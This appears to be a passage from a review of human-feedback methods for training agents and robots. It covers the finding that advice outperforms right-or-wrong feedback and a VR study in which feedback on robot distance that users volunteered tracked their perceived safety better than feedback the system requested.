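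The experiment differs from ordinary interactive shaping in ways that probably helped the volunteers. They could slow the game down, and the program repeated their last advice until they changed it. Their advice also marked one action as best and all the others as bad, which gave the agent more information than a reaction to its last move would. The 50 runs came from only ten people, so the averages are less certain than if 50 people had each done one run.

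That difference in input may matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe a study by Krening and Feigh, who compared right-or-wrong feedback with advice about what to do next. Advice took less training time, produced better agents and gave people a better experience, though giving it requires more knowledge of the task than saying whether an action was right or wrong.

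### Feedback on request and feedback volunteered

An agent can wait for feedback or ask for it. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested which approach gives better information about whether people feel safe around a robot.

One review screened 199 publications on robots that learn from human feedback and kept 20 that had real participants and measured effects on both the person and the robot. It cites ten with fewer than 25 participants. The participants in the larger studies did not represent the robots' intended users. Only one study measured trust, and only one measured perceived safety.

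In Coroiu and colleagues' own experiment, 44 people sorted crates in a virtual-reality workshop while a robot carried crates around them and past two other robots. A pop-up asked whether the robot had kept enough distance, and people answered with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For 21 people, the pop-up appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. The other 23 opened it whenever they liked. The researchers also measured performance without relying on approval. They used the movement logs to calculate how close the robot had come to a collision in the five seconds before each response, and afterwards gave people a questionnaire on perceived safety.

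| | Asked by the system | Volunteered by the user |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21 | 23 |
| Average responses per person | 9.22 | 5.24 |
| Average share of positive responses | 93% | 78% |

Asking people for feedback produced more of it, with no clear increase in mental effort. But volunteered feedback matched people's later safety ratings better. The link was stronger by an estimated 1.0 on the model's scale (95 per cent credible interval 0.13 to 1.9). Volunteered feedback may also have tracked near-collisions with the participant more closely, but the interval for that difference ran from −0.01 to 0.35, so there may be no difference.

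A designer who looked only at the requested feedback would have seen 93 per cent approval and missed much of the unease. The setup may explain part of this gap. The pop-up appeared just as the robot completed a delivery, when people may have felt pleased with it. The robots also stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so people could truthfully call the distance "sufficient" even if it made them uncomfortable.

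Coroiu and colleagues excluded four more people who gave no feedback. Most of them were probably in the group that had to open the pop-up themselves, so the comparison may leave out people who prefer to stay silent. The participants all came from the researchers' own institute, not from a factory. The robot followed a built-in navigation program and didn't learn from the responses, so the experiment can't show that volunteered feedback would train a safer robot.

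The experiment also changed both who started the exchange and when it happened. A system that asked immediately after the robot passed too close might get equally informative answers, but Coroiu and colleagues didn't test one.
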